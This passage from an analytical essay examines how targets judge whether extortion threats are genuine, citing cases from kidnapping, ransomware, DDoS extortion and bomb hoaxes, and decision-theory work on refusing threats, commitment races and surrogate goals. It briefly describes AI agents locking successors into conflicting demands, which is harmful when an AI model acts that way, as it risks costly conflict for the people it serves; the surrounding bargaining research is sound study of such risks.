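Suppose a target judges threats this well, and p is 0.1 before the call. If the threatener sounds sincere, p rises to 0.113, and if she doesn't, it falls to 0.084. With the running example's threshold of 0.1, listening to her could change his decision only if p started between about 0.09 and 0.12.

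A target may do worse than this with a real extortionist. Bond and DePaulo found that people seem deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, and a genuine kidnapper badly wants the family to believe her. A threat also concerns a future act, so if she hasn't decided how she will respond to a refusal, there may be no lie to detect.

Asking a professional doesn't seem to help. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) analysed 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people at detecting lies. Confidence was not significantly related to accuracy either, so a detective's certainty that a caller is bluffing should not reassure the family much.

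People might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few useful signs. Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested both explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* and concluded that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently would improve lie detection more than teaching people which signs to look for. Practical checks work on this principle, because the target asks the threatener for something that a bluffer would struggle to produce.

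### Kidnapping and proof of life

A family that receives a ransom demand can ask for proof of life, which is evidence that the caller holds the missing person and that the person is alive. Families often ask a question that only the hostage could answer, such as the name of a childhood pet. A correct answer suggests that the caller can reach the hostage. It doesn't show that the caller would kill the hostage if the family refused to pay, or release the hostage if it paid.

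A photograph of a supposed hostage does not prove a kidnapping. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims*, a public warning from December 2025, describes "virtual kidnappings", in which criminals claim to hold someone they have not kidnapped. They alter photographs from social media to look like pictures of a hostage and send them to the family with a ransom demand. Comparing these pictures closely with real photographs may reveal a missing tattoo or scar, or the wrong body proportions. Some criminals therefore use timed messages to limit how long the family can study the pictures.

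The FBI advises families to screenshot any photo sent as proof of a kidnapping, to agree on a code word in advance, and always to try contacting the person before considering payment. If the person answers and is safe, the family knows the caller is bluffing. If nobody answers, the family has learned little, since the person may be asleep or on a plane. A flawless photo is also weak evidence of a kidnapping, although a flaw exposes a crude fake.

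All these checks can fail if the supposed hostage cooperates. In 2020 police in New South Wales described eight virtual kidnappings of Chinese students in Australia that year. Callers posing as Chinese officials frightened students into cutting off contact with their families, renting hotel rooms and photographing themselves tied up. Families paid a total of 3.2 million Australian dollars. Nobody was holding the students, but the photographs did show them, they did not answer their phones, and they could have supplied any code word.

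Families can also mistake a real kidnapping for a hoax. When kidnappers seized the 16-year-old John Paul Getty III in Rome in 1973, some people close to the case suspected that he had staged it to get money from his grandfather, the oil magnate J. Paul Getty. The kidnappers later cut off his ear and sent it to a newspaper. This proved that they held him and were willing to maim him, though not strictly that they would kill him. The family paid a reduced ransom and the kidnappers let him go.

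Checking a note can take longer than its deadline allows. CBS News' *Nancy Guthrie ransom notes, including message saying she died, released* describes two notes sent after Guthrie, an 84-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, disappeared. One threatened to kill her unless a multimillion-dollar ransom arrived within a week, and the other said she had died. Investigators believe her abductor probably sent them, according to CBS News' *Nancy Guthrie ransom notes likely came from abductor who said she died*.

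Months later, in late September, Gainor, Bailey and colleagues (2026) reported in *Authorities are investigating a new possible ransom note* that authorities were checking the credibility of another note. Authorities had dismissed it by the start of November, according to CNN's *Authorities rule out new ransom note as not credible* (2026). Strangers can easily send such notes when a disappearance is well known, and the FBI warns families who post about a missing person online to expect false information.

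### Ransomware and sample decryption

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files, making them unusable without a key that the criminals offer to sell. The criminals can carry out their threat just by withholding the key, so the victim has little reason to doubt that they would. The victim needs to know whether they can restore the files and whether they would do so after being paid.

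Ransomware criminals often offer to decrypt a sample of the victim's files. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) quotes a negotiation in which the Akira group demanded a million dollars and offered to decrypt two or three files of up to 10 megabytes each. If the victim chooses the files and gets them back intact, the group can evidently decrypt them. It may still keep the key after the victim pays, or the key may not work on the victim's other machines.

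Meurs and colleagues also examined 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023, using records from the Dutch police and a company that helps victims respond to attacks. Of the 119 victims who paid, 3 never received a key and 8 received one that was late or at first worked only partly or not at all. At least 9 faced a further demand. If no victim had more than one of these problems, about one payer in six had some trouble. Meurs and colleagues think more failures probably went unreported.

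A sample would not have revealed some of these problems. One victim paid about 10,000 euros, and the criminals then said this was the price per server and asked for about 1.3 million. Another received only one of three keys, and got the other two by pointing out that not delivering them would badly damage the criminals' reputation.

That argument applies only to criminals who have a reputation to protect. GuidePoint Security concludes in *Awkward Adolescence*, from its own experience and data, that small, opportunistic and immature groups are much more likely to deceive victims, demand money again and supply tools that don't work. An average failure rate may therefore understate the risk to a victim who has never heard of the group attacking him.

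### Claims to have stolen data

Many ransomware groups also threaten to publish data they say they copied before encrypting it. This is called double extortion. The victim may have no logs showing what left the network, so a group that copied nothing can make the same claim.

Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, studied 452 attacks and, even with hindsight, could not tell in about half of them whether the criminals had taken data. Criminals have good reason to claim that they have. Where the facts were fairly clear, 37.5 percent of victims paid when criminals had taken data and 28.9 percent when they had not. The average first demand was about 3 million euros with theft and 470,000 without, though part of that gap may be because criminals put more effort into richer victims. In the Akira negotiation, the group first said it was preparing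 a list of the data it had taken, and later admitted it had taken none.

Victims can ask for evidence. Meurs and colleagues describe four cases in which criminals offered none and the victims doubted that data had been stolen. Two of these victims paid anyway because they lacked adequate backups. No data from the four victims appeared on the criminals' websites, which suggests but doesn't prove that the victims were right. Police officers told the researchers that some groups publish data only from large organisations, to build a reputation for attacking prominent victims.

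In two other cases the criminals sent a list of files. One victim saw that the list included customers' data and paid to keep it private, although he had backups. The other decided that the files were unimportant and refused, and the criminals published them. He could tell from the list that the threat was genuine, but also that the harm h was smaller than the ransom. Criminals often can't tell what a victim's files are worth to him. *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, by Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, examines this problem in a companion model.

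A list of files is fairly weak evidence that files were stolen, since an intruder can make one without copying anything. Publishing a few real documents is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show how much more the criminals have. It may also do much of the damage that the victim would have paid to avoid.

Meurs and colleagues built a signalling game in which making false evidence harder to produce can help the criminals instead of the victims. In one of their examples, a victim without the decryption key loses 7 in recovery costs, and 6 more if the criminals publish his data. If he pays, he loses 5 in legal and other costs on top of the ransom. There is a 60 percent chance that the criminals have data, in which case producing evidence costs them 1.

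| | Faking evidence costs 2.5 | Faking evidence costs 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends evidence | All criminals | Only those with data |
| Ransom if they have data | 5.6 | 8 |
| Ransom if they don't | 5.6 | 2 |
| Criminals' average profit | 3.95 | 4.95 |
| Victims' average loss | 10.6 | 10.6 |

When faking is cheap, the victim learns nothing from evidence, so he pays an amount based on a 60 percent chance that a theft occurred. He believes the evidence if faking is expensive, and pays more to criminals who send it. Those criminals also save the money they would have spent on fakes. The victim gains nothing by learning the truth, because in this model the criminals know the most he would pay and demand that amount. The target in the running example did benefit from a better test, because the demand stayed at 10 whatever he learned.

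Meurs and colleagues then chose values for their model that seemed realistic to them. They concluded that criminals will most likely claim theft whether or not it happened, and that victims will pay. The values are partly guesses, and the prediction does not fully fit their own cases, which include criminals who had stolen data but sent no evidence of it. Still, both the model and the cases suggest that a victim should give little weight to a claim made without evidence.

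Even a victim who knows that the data were stolen can't verify a criminal's promise to delete them. One group in the 2023 data offered a log of the deletion, but a log or a video shows at most that the criminals deleted one copy. PowerSchool, an American company that sells software to schools, paid hackers after a breach in December 2024 and received a video that appeared to show them deleting the data. By May 2025, someone was using data from the same breach to extort individual school districts.

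### Empty threats against websites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website with traffic from many computers until ordinary visitors can't reach it. Extortionists can threaten this kind of attack by email without having touched the target's network, so the target has no encrypted files or missing data to examine.

In March 2016, a group calling itself the Armada Collective began sending businesses extortion emails demanding between 10 and 50 bitcoins, then worth about $4,600 to $23,000. Prince (2016) reports in *Empty DDoS Threats* that more than 100 current and prospective customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, had received the threats. Nearly all the targets that Cloudflare knew of refused to pay, yet neither Cloudflare nor the other protection companies it consulted had seen any attacks. An analyst at Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency,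 found that victims had nevertheless sent the group more than $100,000.

The emails used the name Armada Collective and told targets to search for it online. An earlier group with that name had carried out attacks before it became inactive in November 2015, and in January 2016 police arrested alleged members of a group that investigators linked to it. Whoever sent the new emails had apparently just borrowed the name, so a target who searched for it would have found a record of real attacks by somebody else.

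The payment instructions contained better evidence. The group promised in its emails that it would know who had paid, but it asked several targets to send the same amount to the same bitcoin address during the same period. Bitcoin payments don't carry the payer's name, so the group couldn't tell which targets had paid.

Even targets who thought an attack was likely had a reason to refuse to pay, because a threatener who can't tell which targets have paid can't spare them.

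But a more careful bluffer could easily avoid this mistake by creating a new bitcoin address for every target, which is practically free. Bluffers also changed names. iTnews' *Fake DDoS blackmailers posing as Lizard Squad* reports that the Armada Collective emails stopped soon after Cloudflare exposed them, and similar ones arrived in the name of Lizard Squad, another feared group.

A target might ask for a demonstration, or the threatener might begin with one. *DDoS Extortion* (Bambenek, 2016) reports that extortionists occasionally used "booter" services, which carry out attacks for a fee, to launch small attacks while threatening larger ones. A small attack doesn't prove that the threatener can carry out a larger one. The original Armada Collective said it could send 500 gigabits per second, but the protection companies never saw more than 60. Prince warned that several other groups did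 follow through on their threats, so targets couldn't safely treat every extortion email as a bluff.

### Threats of violence and bomb hoaxes

Many people who threaten violence demand nothing, so they are not making threats in the sense used so far. The police still have to decide which of them are dangerous. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995), in *Threat Assessment*, distinguish making a threat from posing one. Many people who make threats are never dangerous, and some dangerous people never make a threat.

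One example is John Salvi, who in 1993 told the head of an anti-abortion group that a man who had murdered a doctor was a hero. He had not announced any plan of his own, but his anger worried her so much that she mentioned him to a police officer. In December 1994 a gunman killed two people and wounded five at two abortion clinics in Massachusetts, and prosecutors charged Salvi.

Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston, who have written guides to managing threats, similarly distinguish "hunters", who prepare and carry out attacks, from "howlers", who frighten people without attacking them. In their experience, hunters rarely make threats. This makes sense for an assassin, because a threat would put his victim on guard. But an extortionist must make a threat to get paid, so the finding is a poor reason to assume that she is bluffing.

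Fein and colleagues advise investigators to check whether a person has shown an interest in particular targets, obtained or practised with weapons, followed or approached anyone, or tried to harm himself or others. They then advise asking whether he is moving towards an attack or away from one. Making a will, giving away possessions or breaking a court order could be a sign that he is getting closer.

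Such behaviour is evidence of will as well as means, and it is more convincing than a statement because the person usually isn't doing it to persuade anyone. But investigators learn about it from his relatives, co-workers, letters and court records, and sometimes from an interview, and none of these is available if he is anonymous. Fein and colleagues also warn that an interview may renew the interest of someone who would otherwise have lost it, or lead a desperate person to act before the police can stop him.

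*Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* explains that US Secret Service research found no typical profile of an assassin, but did find behaviours that attackers had in common. Studying attackers can't show how many harmless people do the same things. Suppose one in 1,000 people who come to police attention would attack, and that the warning signs appear in 90 percent of attackers and 5 percent of the others. Fewer than 2 percent of the people with warning signs would then be attackers. Investigators can still use the signs, because their response may be as mild as keeping in touch with the person or helping him with the problem that is driving him.

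*Threat Assessment in Schools*, by Fein, Vossekuil and colleagues, adapted the Secret Service's method for students who may have the intent and capacity to attack. In a related programme in Virginia, the psychologist Dewey Cornell and his colleagues had school teams assess 188 threats by students. The teams judged 70 percent to be "transient", such as remarks made in anger, and took protective steps over the other 30 percent. In a follow-up, principals knew of no threat that a student had carried out.

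This result is encouraging but doesn't show how accurate the teams were. If a student they considered dangerous did nothing, the teams may have misjudged him or stopped him. Serious attacks are also so rare that 188 threats might have led to none even if the teams had judged them at random.

Anonymous bomb threats give the police even less information to check, and hoaxes are common. In September 2024 the governor of Ohio said that Springfield had received at least 33 bomb threats within days, all hoaxes. India's deputy civil aviation minister told parliament that the country's airlines and airports had received 999 hoax threats in 2024 by mid-November, nearly ten times as many as in all of 2023.

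A target that has received 999 hoaxes in a row and no bombs may still have good reason to act on the next threat. Suppose evacuating and searching a building costs 50,000 dollars and would prevent 100 million dollars' worth of harm if there were a bomb. Searching is then worth the money if more than one threat in 2,000 is genuine. After 999 hoaxes, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. It would take about 6,000 consecutive hoaxes to bring that limit down to one in 2,000, and the limit would apply to the next caller only if that caller resembled the earlier ones.

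A search settles whether the caller has the means to carry out the threat, because it shows whether there is a bomb. But the search and the evacuation may be what the caller wanted. A hoaxer with no explosives can close a school or divert an aircraft by making people check.

### Why means are easier to check than will

The means to carry out a threat must exist at some point before the harm, so the target may be able to find evidence of them in time. It is harder to find evidence of what the threatener would do after a refusal, because she hasn't yet faced that choice. She can demonstrate her means without using them up, for instance by decrypting one file out of a million. But she generally has to do some harm to demonstrate her will, as Getty's kidnappers did, and the target can still doubt that she would go further.

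A check on means can still be very useful. If 60 out of 100 threateners lack the means, 30 have the means but not the will, and 10 are genuine, a target in the running example who could identify the first 60 would refuse them and pay the other 40. This would cut his average loss from 10 to 4, while a perfect test would cut it to 1. But the same check would barely help him if nearly all the threateners had the means, as in a street robbery with real guns.

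How much he can rely on a piece of evidence also depends on what a bluffer would need to copy it.

| Evidence | What a bluffer needs to produce it | What she may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a hostage | Online pictures and editing software | The hostage |
| Answer to a private question | The hostage, or someone who knows the answer | The will to harm the hostage |
| Decrypted sample | A way to decrypt the chosen files | A key to everything else |
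| List of stolen files | A look inside the network | Copies of the files |
| Confidential document | At least one stolen file | Anything more damaging |
| Small attack on a website | The fee for a hired attack | The capacity for a large one |
| Separate payment address | Almost nothing | Any means at all |

A threatener has less control over checks that the target can make without her, such as phoning the relative, reading his own network logs or comparing an email with those that other people received. A business on its own could not have known that more than 100 others had received the same Armada Collective email. Sharing information also gave Cloudflare's customers rare evidence of what the sender did after refusals. They could use it only because so many of them had refused, and only while they could recognize the same sender behind the next email.

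## Policies that reduce the need to tell threats apart

A target who can't tell genuine threats from bluffs may still find a response that works against both. The simplest is to refuse everyone. If the threateners in the running example foresee this, none of them can gain by threatening him, so they keep quiet and he loses nothing.

### Refusing every threat

If the threateners don't foresee the refusal, the genuine ones still strike. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 potential threateners are genuine. A target who refuses them all loses 5 per potential threatener, the same as in the mixed equilibrium, and he loses less whenever a genuine threatener learns of the policy in time. The policy is riskier when genuine threateners are common. If 200 of the 1,000 are genuine, a target who always pays loses 10 per potential threatener, and one who always refuses loses 20 if nobody foresees the refusal.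 Refusing is then better only if more than half of the genuine threateners foresee it and keep quiet.

The target also has to keep to the policy after a threat arrives. If he reconsiders once he is sure that the threat is genuine, he will pay, and a threatener who expects this will threaten him. He could bind himself in advance, for instance by handing his money to a trustee with orders never to pay. Some decision theorists think a rational agent would keep to the policy without binding himself.

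*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares, proposes that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output appears, including in other people's predictions of it. In one example, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target a million dollars each if published. She can start a computer program that will publish it unless he wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts his behavior perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay.

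The two standard theories are causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory, which also treats the act as evidence about the world. An agent who follows either theory pays once the letter arrives, because $1,000 is less than a million. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she sends the letter. An agent who follows functional decision theory instead compares a world in which agents like it pay, and therefore receive letters, with one in which they refuse and receive none. It chooses to refuse, so the blackmailer doesn't send it a letter.

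Suppose that 9 times in 10,000, the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. The refuser then loses $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for an agent who pays. Under functional decision theory, the agent should therefore refuse even after receiving the letter, although that means losing a million dollars. If the blackmailer's error rate were above one in 1,000, the agent should pay.

This break-even point is d/h, the same ratio as the yielding threshold, but the target now compares it with the probability that someone would threaten a known refuser and carry the threat out, rather than the probability that the current threat is genuine. If a target who pays would certainly face a threat, the target in the running example should refuse as long as the probability for a known refuser is below 0.1, even when he is sure the current threat is genuine.

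*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Fallenstein, calls this approach "policy selection". The agent picks the best rule for turning observations into actions and follows it whatever it observes. Such theories are "updateless", because the agent chooses the rule before updating on its observations. If someone were about to steal its source code, even an agent that chooses one act at a time would pay for the chance to bind itself to refuse blackmail.

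Functional decision theory requires an agent to know what else would change if its decision procedure gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working this out, and call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The argument for refusing is also much weaker when the threatener hasn't predicted how the target will respond. If a kidnapper knows nothing about a family, the family's willingness to refuse can't have influenced her choice of victim.

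### The threat-ignorer's bad luck

Parfit's coconut story shows how a policy of ignoring threats can be fatal. In one version, Parfit has become a threat-ignorer to escape slavery, but his companion, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up. According to Parfit, Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die, because becoming a threat-ignorer had been a reasonable gamble.

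One could defend the refusal by saying that death is hardly worse than slavery. Parfit therefore adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the threatened man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. If he refuses, he will die to keep a policy he no longer needs.

A functional decision theorist could reply that the companion should still refuse if such lapses are rare enough, and that his death is the unlucky result of a good policy. Parfit would still call the refusal irrational. This disagreement matters to the companion only if it affects what he does. If he agrees with Parfit and can change his mind at the last moment, he will hand over the coconut, and if the person threatening him knows this, she will keep making demands. To be safe from her, he needs a disposition he can't drop, which means he will still have it when the rescue party lands.

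### When both sides commit

The argument for refusing assumes that the threatener adapts to the target's policy, but she has just as much reason to make him adapt to hers. If c = 20, she could commit to making the threat and striking after any refusal, without first finding out how he would respond. The outcome then depends on who sees the other's commitment before choosing.

| | Target | Threatener |
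|---|---|---|
| She sees that he has bound himself to refuse | 0 | 0 |
| He sees that she has bound herself to strike | −10 | +10 |
| Both bind themselves before either looks | −100 | −20 |

Suppose a threatener believes that one target in five has already bound himself to refuse. If she commits to her threat without checking whether her target has done so, she expects to gain 10 × 0.8 − 20 × 0.2 = 4. Suppose a target believes that one threatener in twenty commits without checking, and that the rest check first and threaten anyone still willing to pay. He expects to lose 5 if he binds himself and 10 if he stays willing to pay. Both act sensibly on their beliefs, but if she commits without checking and he has bound himself, he loses 100 and she loses 20.

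*The Commitment Races problem*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how agents who judge acts by their consequences can fall into this trap. It calls them "bullies", because they threaten anyone who might give in and who won't retaliate, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputations. An agent surrounded by cowards has a reason to commit before they do. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may do this before learning that their demands conflict.

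Two updateless agents can still end up in disaster, because each does what looked best given its earlier beliefs, and each may have believed that the other would give way. Either could avoid this by learning about the other and responding, but an opponent who expects that can exploit that willingness to respond.

Targets have an advantage in some circumstances. If many of them face the same threateners, for example, they can agree to refuse together. A compulsory waiting period might also help if each party could see the others' commitments and then withdraw its own at the end, but the parties might then race to influence that final decision. Neither idea guarantees that the threatener will be the one who adapts.

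### Warnings and rolling boulders

A target who refuses every threat still has to recognize one. If a boulder rolls towards his car, he should swerve, because his willingness to swerve didn't set it rolling and won't bring more boulders. He should also pay his mortgage, because a bank that doesn't receive its money is better off repossessing the house and would do so even if it knew that he would never pay. The bank is like someone with c = −5 in the running example, who would gain 5 by inflicting the harm. If the target refused to pay her 10, he would lose 100 without discouraging any threats.

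He therefore has to ask whether the danger would still exist if everyone knew that he never yielded. That question may be easier to answer than whether a threat is genuine, but a threatener can try to mislead him about it. She might send a messenger with no authority to negotiate, build a machine that nobody can call off, or claim that she would enjoy hurting him. Similarly, a driver can't tell by looking at a boulder whether it came loose in the rain or whether someone pushed it because she expected him to swerve, which would make it a threat.

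Refusing every demand can leave a target better off than paying every demand, even if some of the refusals are mistakes. Suppose a target who always pays would receive 100 demands a year, each for 10, and that 5 of them are warnings of harm that would follow a refusal whatever his policy, at a loss of 100 each. If he refuses everything and the threateners foresee it, the other 95 demands are not made, and he loses 500 a year to the warnings instead of paying 1,000. If more than 10 of the 100 demands were warnings, he would do better to pay everyone.

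### Yielding some of the time

Someone who always refuses threats suffers the full harm whenever a genuine threatener wrongly expects him to yield. He could reduce that loss by yielding occasionally, as long as he doesn't yield often enough to make threats worthwhile.

The same idea works in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Suppose the second player thinks an equal split is fair, but the first offers him only $4. If the second player accepts slightly less than five times in six, they still usually reach a deal, but the first player averages slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 and would have done better to offer half.

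The target can make threats unprofitable by keeping his probability of yielding below a threshold, which depends on what the threatener loses if he refuses. A threatener who is committed to carrying out her threat gains d if he yields and loses c if he refuses, so she loses on average if he yields with a probability below c/(c + d). A bluffer loses k instead of c, so the threshold for her is k/(k + d).

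| Threatener, when d = 10 | Her loss if he refuses | Yielding rate must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Bound herself, c = 20 | 20 | 2/3 |
| Bluffer, k = 2 | 2 | 1/6 |
| Genuine, c = 1 | 1 | 1/11 |
| Bluffer with nothing to lose | 0 | No positive rate is low enough |

If the target faced only committed threateners with c = 20, he could yield just under two-thirds of the time and they would still expect to lose by threatening him. If one of them threatened him anyway, the target would lose about 40 on average instead of 100.

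But this target can't tell bluffers from committed threateners, so a bluffer who threatens him gains 10 × 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 6 on average. If he gave in just under 1/6 of the time, the 950 bluffers would stay away, but the 50 genuine threateners with c = 1 would still gain by threatening him. He would refuse about five in six of them and lose about 4.25 per potential threatener, not much less than the 5 he loses in the mixed equilibrium.

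He would have to yield less than one time in eleven to deter them too, and he would then lose about 92 to a genuine threat made by mistake, almost as much as if he always refused. So this policy helps most when he already knows that anyone who threatens him has a lot to lose. Only refusing every time removes the incentive for people who can send thousands of threatening emails for almost nothing.

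The limit on how often he yields also has to apply to the whole encounter. If he yields one time in six whenever someone asks, a bluffer who makes her demand up to five times succeeds about 60 percent of the time. If she loses 2 only when all five demands fail and she backs down, she gains about 5 on average.

He can safely yield more often to smaller demands. The limit for a bluffer with k = 2 rises to 1/2 for a demand of 2 and to 2/3 for a demand of 1.

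### Surrogate goals

A target can also try to make genuine threats less harmful without making threats rarer. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests that an agent adopt an otherwise pointless goal, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who would have threatened to kill the agent could threaten to make the sphere instead. The agent might still hand over its money, but if it mistook a genuine threat for a bluff and refused, the threatener would make the sphere rather than kill the agent.

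*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob delegates the decision to an AI agent and makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob is unharmed.

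In the mixed equilibrium, the target in the running example loses 833 through payments and 4,167 through genuine threats that he refuses. If threats against a surrogate goal replaced all these threats and everyone otherwise behaved as before, he would lose only the 833. The threateners would gain as much as before. Baumann thinks this is an advantage over a commitment to refuse, because threateners might punish a target who makes that commitment to discourage others from doing the same.

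Everyone will behave as before only if the surrogate threat is about as costly to carry out as the original. If a bluffer with c = 20 could carry out the surrogate threat for 1, she would become a genuine threatener. If the surrogate threat were more costly or less effective than the original, threateners would keep threatening the real harm. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as a key obstacle, since either side may not know how attractive the threatener finds each threat.

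A surrogate goal should also be hard to threaten together with the original one. Preventing murder would be a poor choice for someone who fears death threats, because a single threat could target both goals. And the agent shouldn't waste effort on the surrogate goal when there is no threat. Baumann suggests making the goal apply only to threats, but then the agent has to distinguish threats from ordinary trades.

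The threatener must also believe that the agent cares about its surrogate goal. Bob would like to pretend that his agent minds when Alice burns money, and then have it refuse every time. Alice has to tell a real surrogate goal from a fake one, much as the target of an ordinary threat has to tell a genuine threatener from a bluffer. Baumann suggests she might be able to check by accurately simulating the agent, if it is an AI. If she remains unconvinced, she will threaten the real goal, and Bob will be no worse off than before.

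If an agent cares equally about its real goal and its surrogate goal, a threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless threat against the surrogate, even if she believes the agent has adopted it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent somewhat less likely to yield to threats against the real goal. But the agent would then also be less likely to yield to threateners who have never heard of the surrogate goal, and some of their threats may be genuine.

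Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike. Each of their 101 scenarios paired an ordinary threat with a surrogate threat to burn money, at equal cost to the threatener. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best, and a three-step method came close. In that method, the model, prompted separately for each step, checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and responds without seeing the original. Seeing the original might make the model yield less often, because nobody would get hurt.

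The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn for reasons other than a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by about 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for fine-tuning. The experiments used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They tested only the target's behaviour, so they don't show whether threateners would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to threatening it.

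### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both back their demands with armies, the countries fight a devastating war. The countries could instead tell their commissions to leave the armies at home but treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. The commissions would then face the same dilemma, but conflicting demands would do no real harm.

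This assumes that each commission ignores any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and makes equivalent choices in games with the same structure. Each country's instruction must also apply only if the other country gives the same one, since otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players. In their version of Chicken, two players who both dare lose 9 each. If only one dares, he gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both swerve, each gets 3. They could instead agree on what actions and payments will follow from each result, then play with tokens. Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same. Two players who both dare now lose only 2 each, and a player who swerves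 against a daring opponent gets 3. If the players can also sell bets on the result to an outsider, improvements of this kind exist in almost every game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss.

A party might still reject such an improvement for fear of losing bargaining power. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that switch to a better outcome if their default choices clash and both accept the same alternative. Under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that will renegotiate at least far enough to reach the worst payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome. In the running example, the target would then never lose more than the 10 demanded, and the threatener would never end up worse off than if she had kept quiet.

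The case for renegotiation assumes, among other things, that nobody expects others to punish a willingness to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this an open question and points to other risks. If failed bargaining does less damage, for example, each side may make larger demands. The parties may also insist on different improvements, creating a new dispute.

### No-concession policies and payment bans

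Governments have tried to commit to refusing hostage-takers' demands, and the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, compared groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiations led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013.

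*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, 2017) examined the cases of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage abroad since 2001. Kidnappers did not seem to take disproportionately many citizens of countries that made concessions. Among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81 percent of Europeans went free, compared with 25 percent of Americans, whose government officially refuses to make concessions. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Brian Jenkins, 2018) also found little evidence that the policy deters kidnappings.

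These findings can all be true. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they can reach, a payment by one country may encourage kidnapping in general without putting its own citizens at special risk, and a country that refuses to pay would gain little protection. The gap in release rates is probably not due to policy alone, since some jihadist groups may have wanted to kill Americans whatever the US government did.

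The American commitment has also had exceptions. In 2014 the United States released five Taliban detainees in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, and in 2015 it said it would not prosecute families for paying ransoms. A kidnapper who knows the government won't pay may still expect money from the family.

A legal ban on payments is meant to close that gap, but in the running example it works only if nearly everyone obeys. Suppose threateners can't tell which targets will obey. In the mixed equilibrium, targets already refuse 5/6 of threats. If 80 percent of targets obey a ban, the rest can pay more often, and the overall refusal rate stays at 5/6. If between 5/6 and 10/11 of targets obey, the ban deters bluffers but not genuine threateners with c = 1. The threats stop only if more than 10/11 obey.

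In 1991 Italy passed a law that let the authorities freeze the assets of kidnap victims' families. Kidnappings for ransom became rare, but they had already fallen far from their peak in the late 1970s, so the law's contribution is unclear. The law also gave families a reason to hide kidnappings from the police. Colombia banned ransom payments in 1993, but its Constitutional Court soon struck down central parts of the law, in effect accepting that people may pay to save a relative's life.

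North Carolina and Florida have banned public bodies from paying ransomware groups, but threats have continued in both states. In 2024 the group RansomHub published data it said it had stolen from Florida's health department, and in 2025 extortionists using data stolen from PowerSchool sent demands to school districts in North Carolina. These cases can't show whether the bans prevented other attacks.

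Refusing to pay has become much more common even without a general ban. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware groups, reported that the share of victims in its cases who paid fell from 85 percent in early 2019 to 25 percent at the end of 2024. Attacks still remained common. A bluffer in the running example would also keep going if a quarter of targets paid, and ransomware criminals lose even less than she does when a victim refuses.

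One advantage of a ban that covers only public bodies is that criminals can easily find out who is covered. But if it deters them, they may attack private companies instead.
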